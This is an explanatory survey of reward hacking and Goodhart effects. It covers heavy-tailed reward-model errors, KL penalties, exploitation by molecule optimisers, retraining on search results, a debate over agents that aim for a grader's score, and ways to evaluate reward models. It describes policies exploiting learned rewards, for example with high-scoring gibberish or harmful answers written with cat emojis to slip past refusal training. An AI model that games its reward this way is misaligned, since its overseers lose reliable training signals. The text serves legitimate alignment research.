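This experiment used a neural network, many prompts and gradients estimated from samples, so the effect can occur outside the theory's simplified setting. It did not appear every time. In some cases where one instruction was much easier than the other, the model learned both quickly from half points but failed to learn them from the all-or-nothing reward, which gives no signal until the model happens to follow both at once.

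## Does stronger search always make the result worse?

Stronger search can select more error and still improve the result. When Luo and colleagues trained their robot on a learned reward, it opened both the right drawer and the wrong one more often. Whether the true score eventually falls depends on how large the rare errors are and whether they tend to occur on bad inputs.

### How error and true score can rise together

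Suppose that the true scores of a chatbot's responses follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The learned score adds an independent, normally distributed error with mean 0 and variance σ². A response with a learned score of t then has, on average:

true score = t / (1 + σ²)

error = tσ² / (1 + σ²)

The learned scores have a variance of 1 + σ², where 1 comes from the true scores and σ² from the errors. A high learned score is made up of true score and error in the same proportion. Both parts grow with t, so a stronger search finds a better response, but one whose learned score contains more error.

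The table gives averages for best-of-n with σ² = 3, which means that errors cause three quarters of the variation in learned scores.

| Draws (n) | Learned score of the selected response | Its error | Its true score | Highest true score among the n responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 3.08 | 2.31 | 0.77 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 5.02 | 3.76 | 1.25 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 6.48 | 4.86 | 1.62 | 3.24 |
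| 10,000 | 7.70 | 5.78 | 1.93 | 3.85 |

The selected response has half the true score of the best candidate in every row, so the gap between them widens as n grows. Drawing more responses can still be right even as the error and this gap increase, because the selected response's true score also rises.

This learned objective does poorly on the usual test, scoring the better of two random responses higher only two thirds of the time, yet more search always improves the result. The earlier objective with rare flaws did almost perfectly on the same test, but strong search ruined its results.

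### When rare errors are very large

Normally distributed errors are harmless here because very large ones are so rare. A response with a learned score of 10 could have a true score of 0 and an error of 10, or a true score of 2.5 and an error of 7.5. With σ² = 3, the second combination is about 65 times as common, so a response with a high learned score is usually fairly good.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that this can reverse when the errors are heavy-tailed. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of x, and light-tailed otherwise. The normal distribution is light-tailed. Student's t-distribution with three degrees of freedom is heavy-tailed, because its probability of exceeding a large x falls only as 1/x³. Its variance is 3, so it can replace the normal errors without changing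 their variance. With this replacement, the combination with a true score of 2.5 is less than a seventh as common as the one with a true score of 0.

| Learned score | Average true score with normal errors | Average true score with heavy-tailed errors |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 1.25 | 0.83 |
| 10 | 2.50 | 0.41 |
| 20 | 5.00 | 0.20 |

At a learned score of 3, the heavy-tailed objective is the better guide, since most of its errors are smaller than normally distributed errors of the same variance. Under strong search it becomes almost useless, because the highest-scoring of 10,000 responses would typically have a learned score of about 25, nearly all of it error.

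Kwa and colleagues prove general versions of the results in both columns for an optimiser that picks at random among inputs that score above a threshold. If the error is heavy-tailed and the true score has a sufficiently thinner tail, the average true score falls back to the base distribution's average as the threshold rises. They call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. If the error's tail shrinks faster than any exponential and the true score has no upper limit, the average true score grows without limit as the threshold rises. Both proofs assume the error is independent of the true score.

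### What a KL penalty can and cannot prevent

With independent, light-tailed errors, a KL penalty works remarkably well. If the learned score is the true score plus an independent error, the factor by which the ideal policy multiplies each base probability, exp(R̂/β), splits in two:

exp(R̂/β) = exp(true score/β) × exp(error/β)

The second factor is independent of the true score, so the policy reaches the same average true score as it would with a perfect reward model, and the errors only increase its KL divergence. In the normal example with a penalty weight of β = 0.5, the average true score is 2 with or without the errors, but the errors raise the KL divergence from 2 to 8.

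Kwa and colleagues conclude that if the true score has no upper limit, and both it and the error are light-tailed, the true score grows without limit as the penalty weight β shrinks. Their condition is slightly too weak, because exp(error/β) must also have a finite average. If the error's tail shrinks like e⁻ˣ, the average is infinite when β is 1 or less. Normal errors give a finite average for every β.

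When errors are heavy-tailed, a policy can reach a huge learned score with almost no KL divergence from the base model. It behaves like the base model nearly all the time but occasionally gives a response with an enormous error. The table shows this for the Student errors above. In each row, the policy raises the share of responses whose error exceeds a threshold and otherwise keeps the base distribution's proportions.

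| Threshold | Share of responses above it | Average error | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.5% | 3.8 | 0.23 |
| 10,000 | 0.063% | 9.5 | 0.012 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0016% | 24 | 0.0005 |

The average error rises while the KL divergence shrinks towards zero. With normal errors of the same variance, an average error of 24 would require a KL divergence of about 95. The true score hardly changes, because a tiny KL divergence cannot change the average of a light-tailed quantity by much. The learned score would therefore rise greatly even though the policy was no better than the one training started with.

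Kwa and colleagues prove that such policies exist for any heavy-tailed learned score, including that of a language model writing one token at a time. This proof doesn't assume independence, but it also doesn't show that training would find one of the policies. They think training with an ordinary KL penalty is more likely to make both the learned score and the KL divergence large, which could let the true score grow too. They expect more trouble when engineers hold the KL divergence at a fixed value, because a policy can then keep raising its learned score by making its rare errors more extreme.

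Capping the reward rules out this failure but can introduce another error. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent whose reward is its profit. Financial returns are heavy-tailed, so an agent with capped rewards would have no incentive to prefer a large loss to a ruinous one.

### Why light-tailed reward models still fail

To find out which case applies in practice, Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. The smaller model's scores for 30,000 random token sequences looked roughly normally distributed, and so did the larger model's scores for 16,000 texts written by a chatbot, Llama 7B-chat. The larger model's scores for random token sequences were ambiguous, with one outlier that could indicate a heavy tail.

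Sampling can miss rare extremes, so they also used a faster version of GCG, the token-swapping method described earlier, to search for text that the larger model scored highly. The best text it found scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33 for the chatbot's text, and had a log-probability of about −1,340 under the chatbot. A policy that wrote this text 1% of the time would raise its average score by only about 0.02, at a KL divergence of about 13. Best-of-n would need more than a million draws to reach that divergence.

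The gibberish that Zhang, Huo and colleagues found on a newer reward model scored far higher, but such scores make the tail heavy only if the base model produces such text often enough. Kwa and colleagues' text averaged a log-probability of about −10 per token over 133 tokens. If 2,048 tokens of gibberish were equally improbable per token, a policy that wrote it 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of about 200 from the base model. Zhang and colleagues' policy could write it because they trained without a KL penalty. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that they searched only a small part of the possible texts, so they could have missed a heavy tail.

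If errors are light-tailed, the theory predicts that more optimisation will keep helping, yet Gao and colleagues saw the gold score fall. Kwa and colleagues think this happened because the independence assumption failed. The error in a reward model may be larger on bad responses, for example because the features that raise a response's score also make the response worse.

Kwa and colleagues give an example in which search fails even though the error averages zero at every true score. True scores are normal with variance 1. The learned score has a normal error with variance 4 when the true score is between −1 and 1, and no error otherwise. A very high learned score therefore comes from either an exceptionally good response or a mediocre one with a large error, and the second is far more common. As the threshold for the learned score rises, the average true score of the responses that pass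 it approaches 1, because the better mediocre responses need slightly less error to pass. Kwa and colleagues give the limit as zero, but with either limit, strong enough search selects mostly mediocre responses.

The objective with rare flaws is a simpler case of dependence. Its errors never exceed 2, so they cannot be heavy-tailed, but they all fall on inputs with a true score of zero. Kwa and colleagues mention other possible explanations for the fall that Gao and colleagues observed. Better searches might find heavy tails in open reward models, or the reward models in that experiment might have had heavier tails than the open ones.

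Dependence between the errors and output quality seems the most likely explanation in the cases where researchers could see what went wrong. The translation model's errors favoured short output, which was usually bad, and Robometer's errors favoured attempts that opened the wrong drawer. We can't infer the effect of search from the size of the errors alone, because errors of the same size that were independent of quality would have done no harm.

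### A dispute over optimised molecules

The strongest empirical objection to blaming search comes from drug design. Chemists train a model to predict whether a molecule will act on a biological target, then use an optimiser to generate molecules with high predicted activity. *On Failure Modes of Molecule Generators and Optimizers* (Renz, Van Rompaey and colleagues, 2019) points out ways such generators fail that standard measures miss. *Explaining and avoiding failure modes in goal-directed generation of small molecules* (Langevin, Vuilleumier and Bianciotto, 2022) describes the 2019 experiment in detail and disputes its conclusion.

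Renz and colleagues used three small public datasets, each with 667 or 842 molecules, of which between 40 and 140 were active. They split each dataset at random into two halves with the same share of active molecules and trained three classifiers:

- The optimisation model learned from the first half and supplied the score that the optimisers maximised.
- The model control learned from the same half with a different random seed.
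- The data control learned from the other half.

All three models were random forests, which are collections of decision trees that vote, and the score was the share of trees voting "active". Renz and colleagues ran each of three optimisers ten times. One mutated and recombined molecules, another repeatedly retrained a language model on its own best molecules, and the third searched a continuous space whose points a neural network could translate into molecules.

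The optimisation score rose steadily, but the control scores lagged far behind and sometimes fell. Renz and colleagues concluded that the optimisers were exploiting quirks specific to one model and one half of the data. They recommended ending the search when the control scores stopped rising.

Langevin and colleagues object that this reasoning assumes the three classifiers agree about high-scoring molecules before any optimisation. To test the assumption, they set aside a tenth of each dataset, trained the classifiers on the rest and compared how the classifiers scored the unused molecules. Few of these molecules scored highly, so the researchers added close chemical variants to get smoother estimates.

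The classifiers already disagreed before optimisation. The average difference between the optimisation model's score and the data control's grew with the optimisation score, reaching about 0.3 for the highest-scoring molecules. In the dataset for the target EGFR, the top molecules scored between 0.5 and 0.6 with the optimisation model but below 0.2 with the data control. An optimiser would therefore produce a large gap even if it found only ordinary molecules.

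Langevin and colleagues then used these molecules to predict the control scores at each stage of the optimisation. They matched each optimised molecule to unused molecules with a similar optimisation score and drew from those molecules' control scores. This gave a range that should contain the control scores of 95% of molecules if the search had no special effect. The observed control scores stayed above the bottom of the range.

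In the normal model, a gap of this kind can arise without unfamiliar inputs. If the true value has variance 1 and two learned objectives have independent errors, each with variance 3, an input that scores t on the objective being optimised scores t/4 on average on the other, which serves as the control. The average gap is therefore 3t/4, and it grows as the search finds higher scores. The control score also rises, so a falling control score is better evidence of harmful search than one that rises more slowly than the score being optimised.

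Langevin and colleagues' test was also lenient. It compared control scores averaged over many molecules with a range that describes individual molecules, and an average can be well below its expected value and still fall inside such a range. The unused EGFR molecules provide no comparison for optimisation scores above 0.6. Langevin and colleagues acknowledge that their result doesn't rule out exploitation by the optimisers.

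They then built two tasks in which the classifiers agreed from the start. The first used a different dataset, with similar molecules put into opposite halves. The second kept one of the original datasets but used more trees and required at least three molecules in each final branch, which discourages a tree from memorising single examples. The optimisers now raised all three scores together.

This shows that a large gap isn't inevitable. But Langevin and colleagues also changed where the optimisers started, from the broad collection of molecules that Renz and colleagues had used to the unused part of the dataset, which is close to the training data. That may have limited how far the search moved from the training data, so better agreement between the classifiers may not fully explain the smaller gap.

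Agreement between the classifiers also didn't make the molecules useful. Some of the language model's molecules contained long sulphur chains and repeated rings unlike anything in a real drug. All the classifiers used the same features and type of model, so they could share a mistake, and none of them had learned whether a chemist could make the molecule. A control model can reveal only the errors it doesn't share, as with the reward models that Eisenstein and colleagues compared.

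The two papers therefore disagree less than they seem to. Renz and colleagues showed that a high learned score overstated what another model would predict. Langevin and colleagues showed that this overstatement already exists among ordinary high-scoring molecules. Choosing molecules for their scores is itself a search, so this result does not contradict the claim that stronger search selects more error. It weakens the claim that the overstatement came from flaws that only an optimiser could find.

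### Measuring the two kinds of bias

Kajino, Miyaguchi and Osogami (2023), in *Biases in Evaluation of Molecular Optimization Methods and Bias Reduction Strategies*, say that these studies left no consensus, and propose a way to separate the possible causes. Let f̂ be the model trained on the available data, f∞ the model that the same method would learn from unlimited data of the same kind, and f* the true property. For the molecules that an optimiser generates, the average error splits into two parts:

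average of (f̂ − f*) = average of (f̂ − f∞) + average of (f∞ − f*)

The first part comes from training both the predictor and the generator on the same limited data. It shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of training molecules. The second part remains no matter how much data of the same kind the chemists collect. It arises when the model cannot represent the true property exactly and fits it best on molecules unlike those the optimiser produces.

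To measure both parts, Kajino and colleagues needed a true property that they could compute, so they used the outputs of an existing model of how strongly molecules act on a receptor called CCR5. They then trained new predictors on those outputs. With 128 training molecules, the part that more data would not remove was about twice as large as the other part.

The search still helped. Molecules from the optimised generator had an average true score of about 6.8, compared with 5.8 for those from a random one. The generator could apply only one chemical reaction per molecule, which limited the molecules it could make. A longer sequence of reactions might have given a different result.

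Kajino and colleagues also show that a control model trained on held-out molecules has errors of its own, which can be about as large as the bias it should measure. They instead repeated the whole procedure on random resamples of the data and measured how much the score was inflated each time. This corrected part of the bias from limited data. Keeping the generator closer to the training molecules reduced the other part, but the molecules it produced then had lower true scores.

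*Generative Deep Learning for de Novo Drug Design*, a review of the field, still lists exploitation among the main challenges of optimising molecules against a scoring function.

### Retraining on what the search finds

The discussion so far has assumed that the learned objective stays fixed during the search. If people can find the true score of each result the search returns, they can add the result and its score to the training data, which makes strong search an efficient way to find errors.

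Suppose the objective with flaws on 0.01% of inputs has ten equally common kinds of flaw, and retraining on one labelled example of a kind removes it. An engineer who labels random inputs would need about 293,000 labels on average to find all ten kinds. Labelling only the winner of best-of-100, and retraining after each flaw, would reduce that to about 2,900. Best-of-100,000 gives the worst result on the original objective, but repairing the objective this way would take only about 11 labels.

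In iterated preference learning, engineers train a policy on a reward model, ask people to compare the new policy's responses, retrain the reward model on those comparisons, and repeat. Because each round compares responses from the latest policy, the reward model learns about responses that the starting policy rarely wrote.

Kajino and colleagues suggest a related schedule for chemists who can make only a limited number of new measurements. The generator would first explore without constraints, then stay closer to molecules that the data cover. Early mistakes would provide useful data, and the final molecules would come from a region where predictions are more reliable.

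AlphaZero, a program from the AI company DeepMind that taught itself chess, shogi and Go, shows how well search can work with a learned objective. That objective is its value network, which estimates which side will win from a given position. The program searches many continuations, uses the network to evaluate the positions it reaches, and plays the move that looks best. After each game, the result becomes a training label for the positions in that game.

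If the network overrates a position, the search steers towards it, the program tends to lose from there, and training lowers the estimate. A stronger search plays better moves after that position, so the result is better evidence of the position's value. Underrated positions get fewer visits, so training corrects those errors more slowly. AlphaZero adds random noise to its choice of moves partly to keep exploring.

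The rules of the game give AlphaZero the true result without human judgment, an advantage that most learned objectives lack. With chatbots, a person must judge each response, and responses chosen to fool a reward model may also fool that person, just as Bukharin and colleagues' attacks seem to have fooled the language model that checked them.

Retraining to fix one flaw also may not fix others. It protected Bukharin and colleagues' reward model against their own search but did not help Nguyen and colleagues' digit classifier, so an engineer who has retrained a model against one optimiser still has to test it against another.

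### Does the fault lie in search or in the agent's aim?

Some AI alignment researchers think the danger comes from a particular kind of agent rather than from search itself. This agent uses a grader to predict how good each possible plan is, then carries out the plan with the highest grade. If its designers want diamonds, the grader might estimate how many diamonds each plan would produce. The agent aims only for a high estimate, so a plan that gets one through the grader's error meets that aim even if it would produce few diamonds. The number of possible plans also grows exponentially with their length, which makes it very hard to build a grader with no exploitable error.

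These researchers contrast it with an agent that wants the diamonds themselves. This agent may also misjudge a plan, but a mistake would leave it with fewer diamonds, so it has a reason to avoid mistakes. It could also foresee that rating every conceivable plan and choosing the highest-rated tends to select a misleading one, and plan in some other way. People deciding how to get to a shop think of two or three routes rather than searching all possible sequences of movements for the one they would find most convincing.

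Critics reply that the problem returns when someone has to give the agent its goal. Suppose people mistake pictures of diamonds for real ones during training and reward the plan that produced the pictures. The agent may then learn to pursue pictures, and it will do so as capably as it would have pursued diamonds. The critics also doubt that considering only a few plans makes an agent safe, because safety depends on how the agent came up with them. A grader need not be perfect, as long as the agent using it cannot find its errors.

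A harder case for both sides is an agent that wants diamonds, discovers a more efficient process that leaves some impurities, and has to decide whether the product still counts as diamond. In searching for efficient processes, it also searches for borderline cases, where its concept of diamond is least reliable. Defenders of the distinction answer that this agent would want to settle the question correctly, whereas the grade-seeking agent would welcome any doubt that raised the grade. Critics respond that an agent with no standard beyond its grader cannot regard the grade as mistaken, and that an agent able to question its grader could be just as careful as the diamond-seeking one.

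Some critics also expect competition to favour agents that search harder. They add that people consider few plans yet still fall for scams and destructive ideologies. Their opponents attribute many of those failures to deliberate deception, and argue that checking every plan, including the most misleading ones, wastes effort that a sensible agent would spend elsewhere.

The experiments with reward models cannot establish how a future agent will plan, but they are relevant to how engineers train it. Best-of-n and policy optimisation favour outputs with high learned scores, whatever the system producing them is aiming for. Training with Robometer made Luo and colleagues' robot open the wrong drawer more often, and this did not require the robot to aim for a high score.

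## Can a reward model be evaluated without naming an optimiser?

Training a policy on a reward model is a resource-intensive way to test it, and Wen and colleagues note that a bad result may be due to the training rather than the reward model. A good result can also mislead. Gleave and colleagues imagine an agent that can reach three states, A, B and C, which its user prefers in that order. If the learned reward ranks them A, C, B, the agent still goes to A and passes the test. If A later becomes unreachable, the agent will go to C, the state the user likes least.

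Engineers who want a result that holds for any optimiser could measure the reward model's accuracy on a fixed set of comparisons, compute its distance from the true reward, or prove that a low enough test error limits regret.

### Accuracy on fixed comparisons

Wen and colleagues used their ten reward models with flipped labels to test how well accuracy predicts the outcome of optimisation. Pairing each gold model with the other nine gave 90 combinations of a gold and a learned objective. They measured accuracy on the benchmark RewardBench and then ran best-of-n and PPO, starting from the chatbot Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Their measure of the outcome is the normalised drop ratio:

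(G_learned − G_start) / (G_gold − G_start)

G_start is the gold score of the starting policy. G_learned is the gold score after optimising the learned objective, and G_gold is the gold score after optimising the gold model with the same settings. A ratio of 1 means the learned objective worked as well as the gold model, 0 means it brought no improvement, and a negative ratio means it made the policy worse.

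The rank correlation between accuracy and this ratio was 0.753 under best-of-n and 0.610 under PPO. Accuracy is therefore informative, but reward models of similar accuracy could still lead to quite different policies. For each gold model, Wen and colleagues also took the most accurate reward model and recorded one divided by the rank of its policy. This value averaged 0.633 under best-of-n and 0.517 under PPO. A reward model that always produced the second-best policy would score 0.5.

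Wen and colleagues attribute the difference to best-of-n optimising in a more localised and stable way than PPO. But the gap also depends on the test data. When the test responses came from the policy's own starting model, the correlations were almost equal, at 0.644 for best-of-n and 0.648 for PPO.

The most informative test pairs also differ between the two optimisers. Wen and colleagues sorted the responses to each prompt by gold score and built test sets from different parts of the ranking. For best-of-n, accuracy predicted the outcome best when the preferred response came from the middle of the ranking and the rejected one from lower down. For PPO, it predicted the outcome best when the preferred response came from the top and the rejected one from the middle. PPO pushes the policy further, so it matters more whether the reward model can tell good responses from very good ones. A test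 set built for one optimiser may therefore be a poor test for the other.

The most useful test prompts also depend on the optimiser. Under best-of-n, accuracy on maths prompts was the best predictor of results on maths prompts, with a correlation of 0.610. Under PPO that correlation was only 0.145, lower than for accuracy on any other kind of prompt. Wen and colleagues suggest that different kinds of prompt influence each other during PPO. This cannot happen under best-of-n, which treats each prompt separately. Labelling five responses per prompt instead of two raised the correlation slightly for both optimisers, from 0.635 to 0.656 and from 0.642 to 0.671. With a fixed labelling budget, however, the extra responses gave no significant advantage under PPO.

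### When accuracy would be enough

Under one assumption, accuracy would tell an engineer everything about best-of-n. Suppose that true scores are normally distributed and that errors are normal and independent of them, as in the earlier example of noisy scores. If the correlation between true and learned scores is ρ, best-of-n achieves a share ρ of the gain it would achieve with a perfect reward model, whatever n is. Pairwise accuracy is 1 − arccos(ρ)/π, so

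normalised drop ratio = cos(π × (1 − accuracy))

An accuracy of 67% then gives a ratio of 0.50, 80% gives 0.81 and 90% gives 0.95.

Wen and colleagues compared their best-of-n results with a theoretical curve that also assumes independent normal errors, and found outliers that the curve did not explain. When the gold model was the reward model trained on unflipped labels, the gold score hardly fell as n grew. When it was the one trained with 15% of labels flipped, the gold score fell for nearly all the other reward models, although some of these combinations had similar accuracy. Independent normal errors cannot cause such a fall. So even errors from randomly flipped labels broke the assumption, and the errors of ordinary reward models are less likely to be random.

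### Do newer benchmarks predict better?

RewardBench became a poor guide as reward models improved. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reports that among the top models, higher RewardBench scores correlated with worse policies after training. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) introduced a harder successor with new prompts written by people. Reward models score about 20 points lower on it than on the original, and the paper reports that its scores correlate highly with performance in later use.

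According to *Beyond Rubrics* (2026), the new benchmark has 1,865 cases in six subsets, including factuality, maths and safety. Except in the ties subset, each case has one good response and three rejected ones, and the reward model has to score the good one highest. A random guess is right 25% of the time, compared with 50% when comparing two responses, which may explain part of the drop in scores.

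Accuracy benchmarks for reward models use a very weak optimiser on a fixed pool of responses. A pairwise test amounts to best-of-2, and a test that picks the highest-scoring of four responses amounts to best-of-4. Engineers then extrapolate the results to much stronger search.

Shang and colleagues tested how well that extrapolation works for policy optimisation. They chose 13 existing reward models with a wide range of RewardBench 2 scores and used another as the gold model. They used RLOO, which takes less compute than PPO, to train four small language models against each of the 13. The rank correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the rise in gold score stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. Accuracy here was measured on the training prompts, but they report similar trends for accuracy on RewardBench 2.

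With only 13 reward models, a correlation has to exceed about 0.55 before chance becomes an unlikely explanation, so a moderate relation could still exist. But the result is much weaker than the 0.610 that Wen and colleagues found for PPO, probably in part because their ten reward models differed only in their share of flipped labels, whereas existing reward models differ in many other ways that accuracy doesn't capture.

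Shang and colleagues also tried a harm-aware accuracy based on their theory of which errors affect training. Ordinary accuracy counts a case as correct if every rejected response scores below the preferred one. The harm-aware version also counts it as correct if every rejected response scores below the policy's average:

highest learned score among the rejected responses < max(learned score of the preferred response, policy's average learned score)

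According to that theory, misranking responses with below-average scores usually does little damage. This version of accuracy usually predicted the result of training better than ordinary accuracy did, but its correlations also stayed below 0.4. Giving more weight to responses that the policy was likely to write did not consistently improve the predictions.

Computing harm-aware accuracy requires sampling responses from the policy. This takes much less compute than training, but the result applies only to that combination of reward model and policy. Best-of-n would need a different correction, because it uses only the order of the scores and never compares them with an average.

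### Error and ranking in design problems

The same question arises for the surrogates engineers use in design. In *Offline Model-Based Optimization by Learning to Rank*, Tan, Xue and colleagues (2024) asked whether a surrogate's error outside its training data would predict the quality of the final design. They trained five kinds of surrogate, including the conservative one that Trabucco and colleagues proposed, with eight random seeds each. They measured each surrogate's squared error on high-scoring designs left out of the training data, then ran gradient ascent on the surrogate to find new designs.

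The squared error was almost unrelated to the quality of the resulting designs, even when it was measured outside the training data. The rank correlation was 0.23 for the body of D'Kitty, a four-legged robot, and −0.24 for eight-letter DNA sequences, where a positive value means that surrogates with lower error led to better designs.

Squared error can fail because it penalises mistakes that don't affect a search. A surrogate that adds 10 to every prediction has an enormous squared error but ranks all designs correctly, so exact search still returns the best one. Tan and colleagues instead measured ranking. For each k, they took the k designs that the surrogate scored highest and the k that were truly best, and computed the share that the two lists had in common:

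precision at k = (number of designs on both lists) / k

They then averaged this share over all values of k. A perfect ranking gets 1 and a random one about 0.5.

This ranking measure had a correlation of 0.64 with the final result for the D'Kitty robot and 0.52 for the DNA problem. The paper's wider comparison gives a lower figure for D'Kitty, 0.50, and adds three problems, with correlations of 0.26 for another robot, 0.10 for superconductors and −0.09 for DNA sequences of ten letters. The measure predicted the final result better than squared error did on all five problems, but it was still a weak predictor on the three added ones.

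The test set may be part of the reason. All its designs have high true scores, so it can show whether a surrogate confuses good designs with very good ones, but not whether the surrogate would rank a terrible design above them all. An optimiser can expose that error by finding such a design.

Ranking also ignores the size of the scores, which gradient ascent uses. Tan and colleagues had to rescale the predictions of surrogates trained to rank, because a fixed step size would otherwise have moved designs by very different distances. Razin and colleagues' squeezed gold model ranked everything correctly, but the very small differences between its scores caused a similar problem for policy optimisation.

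The choice of optimiser still mattered after Tan and colleagues switched existing methods to a ranking loss. On the Ant robot, CMA-ES averaged 1.92 and gradient ascent 0.28. Trabucco and colleagues' comparison showed much the same pattern.

### Distances between reward functions

Accuracy measures how often a reward model agrees with labels. If the true reward is available, as in a simulation, researchers can instead compare the model with it directly. The methods for this come from tasks with many steps, where the reward R(s, a, s′) depends on the current state s, the action a and the next state s′. A policy's return is the sum of its rewards over time, with the reward at each later step multiplied by another factor of γ, a number slightly below 1.

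Subtracting one reward function from another is a misleading way to measure how far apart they are. *STARC* points out that multiplying every reward by a large number leaves the ranking of policies unchanged but makes the difference huge. Changing the sign of very small rewards reverses the ranking but makes only a small difference.

Two reward functions can also differ by potential shaping, which does not change the best policy. Potential shaping adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to every reward, where Φ is any bounded function of the state. For example, a robot might gain points for moving towards its goal and lose them for moving away. Over a whole journey these additions cancel, except for a part that depends only on the starting state, so no policy gains an advantage.

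Gleave and colleagues' distance, EPIC, removes both kinds of difference. It first cancels the shaping by computing

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

where E is the average over states S and S′ and actions A drawn independently at random. It then computes the correlation ρ between the two results over a chosen set of transitions, called the coverage distribution. The distance is

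D = √((1 − ρ)/2)

which is 0 for equivalent rewards and 1 for opposite ones. Correlation ignores scale, so multiplying all rewards by a positive number doesn't affect D.

Gleave and colleagues prove that the regret of a policy that is optimal for the learned reward is at most

16 × K × ‖R‖ × D / (1 − γ)

Here ‖R‖ measures the size of the true reward. The policies optimal for the learned reward and the true reward each make any transition at most K times as often as the coverage distribution does. K plays the same role as the density ratio in the earlier bound for best-of-n. One can compute D without an optimiser, but D limits the regret only if the coverage distribution includes the transitions an optimised policy would make.

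The earlier learned objective with rare flaws shows how loose this bound can be. For a single prompt and a single step, cancelling the shaping only subtracts a constant from every score. If one response in 10,000 is a flaw, D is about 0.035, which looks excellent. But if all responses are equally likely under the coverage distribution, K is 10,000 and the bound on regret is more than 3,000, even though regret can't exceed 1 on this scale. The noisy objective has a much worse D of 0.5, because errors cause three quarters of the variation in its scores, yet more search always improves its results.

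In Gleave and colleagues' own experiments, EPIC predicted how well policies would do and gave similar results across a range of coverage distributions. They also suggest that when the true reward is unknown, engineers could group reward models by their EPIC distance from each other and put more trust in large groups, because several methods had arrived at a similar answer. This is risky because models can also agree when they have learned the same mistake, and Eisenstein and colleagues' reward models did share errors.

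Another weakness of EPIC is that it draws S and S′ independently. It may therefore evaluate transitions that are impossible and absent from the training data, such as a robot jumping from one end of a room to the other. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* argues that learned rewards are inaccurate on such transitions. It proposes a distance that draws next states from the environment's real dynamics, but the results then apply only to that environment.

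### A bound for every optimiser

*STARC* goes further and bounds the regret for every pair of policies, not only the optimal ones. Its distances also use the environment's dynamics. The calculation begins by putting each reward function into a standard form, for example

c(R)(s, a, s′) = E[R(s, a, S′) − V(s) + γV(S′)]

where S′ is a next state drawn from the environment and V(s) is the average return of some fixed policy from state s. It then divides each result by its own size and measures the distance between the two.

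*STARC* proves that such a distance gives both an upper and a lower limit on the worst-case regret, so a small distance guarantees that no optimiser can cause much regret, and a large one means that some optimiser could. EPIC has no such lower limit. Gleave and colleagues note that if an environment moves to a random state whatever the agent does, all policies get the same return and no reward error can cause regret.

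This is evidence against the strong form of the claim, that a reward model's error has no definite value until someone names an optimiser. The distance depends only on the two reward functions and the environment, and the limit holds for any way of choosing a policy.

However, the limit involves a constant that can be very large. Suppose again that one of 10,000 responses is a flaw, and that we measure distance by the squared differences over all responses. The *STARC* distance is then about 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 2, but exact search still loses everything there was to gain. With one flaw in a million responses, the distance falls to 0.007 and the loss is just as bad, so the constant has to be ten times larger.

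*STARC* also allows engineers to use the largest single difference as the distance. In this example the distance is then 2, the maximum, however rare the flaw is. This definition needs no optimiser, but computing the distance requires an exact one, because an engineer must search all possible responses for the largest difference. Nobody can do that for a chatbot.

### Ranking all outcomes or only the best

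A ranking of outcomes is easier to compute than these distances. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill, 2026) compares how learned and true rewards rank 500 trajectories, which are complete records of what an agent did. The tasks are setting pandemic restrictions, giving insulin to diabetes patients and controlling cars on a motorway. The paper measures agreement with Kendall's tau, the share of pairs that both rewards rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders. Without ties, this is twice the pairwise accuracy minus one. For one insulin reward, the paper's method reached a tau of 0.85, or a pairwise accuracy of between 92% and 93%.

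Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues chose this measure over finding the best policies for the learned reward and scoring them with the true one, because in their tasks training any policy takes a lot of compute and finding an optimal one is infeasible. They also argue that with a large and varied enough set of trajectories, the measure shows how a reward ranks all outcomes, not only the highest-ranked ones that a particular policy produced. Gleave and colleagues' three-state example supports them, since testing only the top outcome would miss the error between B and C.

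An average over all pairs gives little weight to the few outcomes that strong search selects. The 500 trajectories also come from policies at various stages of training on the true reward. A policy trained on the learned reward may produce different trajectories, so the test may miss those that exploit the learned reward's errors. Ranking everything is a good way to compare rewards whose future use is unknown, but a high average doesn't mean that the top of the ranking is sound.

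### What a worst-case guarantee costs

A small enough test error can limit regret on its own. Fluri and colleagues prove this for the average error on a data distribution. They call a distribution safe for a given error and regret limit if, for every reward model with an error that low, any policy optimal for that model has regret below the limit. If the distribution gives some probability to every possible state and action, there is always an error small enough to make it safe. The same holds with a regularisation term such as a KL penalty, provided the starting policy already meets the regret limit.

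A simple case shows why this works and why it requires such a low average error. Suppose that the best response to a prompt is worth 1 and a bad response, which makes up a share p of the data, is worth 0. An exact optimiser chooses the bad response only if the reward model overrates it, underrates the best one, or both, by a total of more than 1. If all of that error is on the bad response, it adds about p to the average error. An average error smaller than the share of the rarest response therefore rules out a regret of 1, because errors totalling more than 1 would push the average above that share, whichever of the responses they fell on.

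For a chatbot, that share can be as low as the 10⁻⁹⁰ calculated earlier for strings of 20 tokens, and no test could confirm an average error that small. Fluri and colleagues acknowledge that reaching an error as low as their guarantee requires is infeasible in most realistic settings.

If the engineer instead sets an achievable error level in advance, many realistic data distributions are unsafe. Fluri and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that should refuse dangerous requests. Its training data contain low-scored harmful answers in ordinary English, but hardly any with a cat emoji in place of every space. A reward model could score harmful answers in that style highly with almost no effect on its average error, and a policy could learn to produce them.

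In some tasks, no choice of data would help. Suppose the best response is worth 1, more than 1,000 bad responses are worth 0, and an engineer accepts an average error of up to 0.001. At least one bad response must make up less than 0.001 of the data, however the engineer distributes it. A reward model can rate that response just above 1 and stay within the error limit, and an exact optimiser will then choose it. Collecting more examples of one bad response leaves a smaller share of the data for the others.

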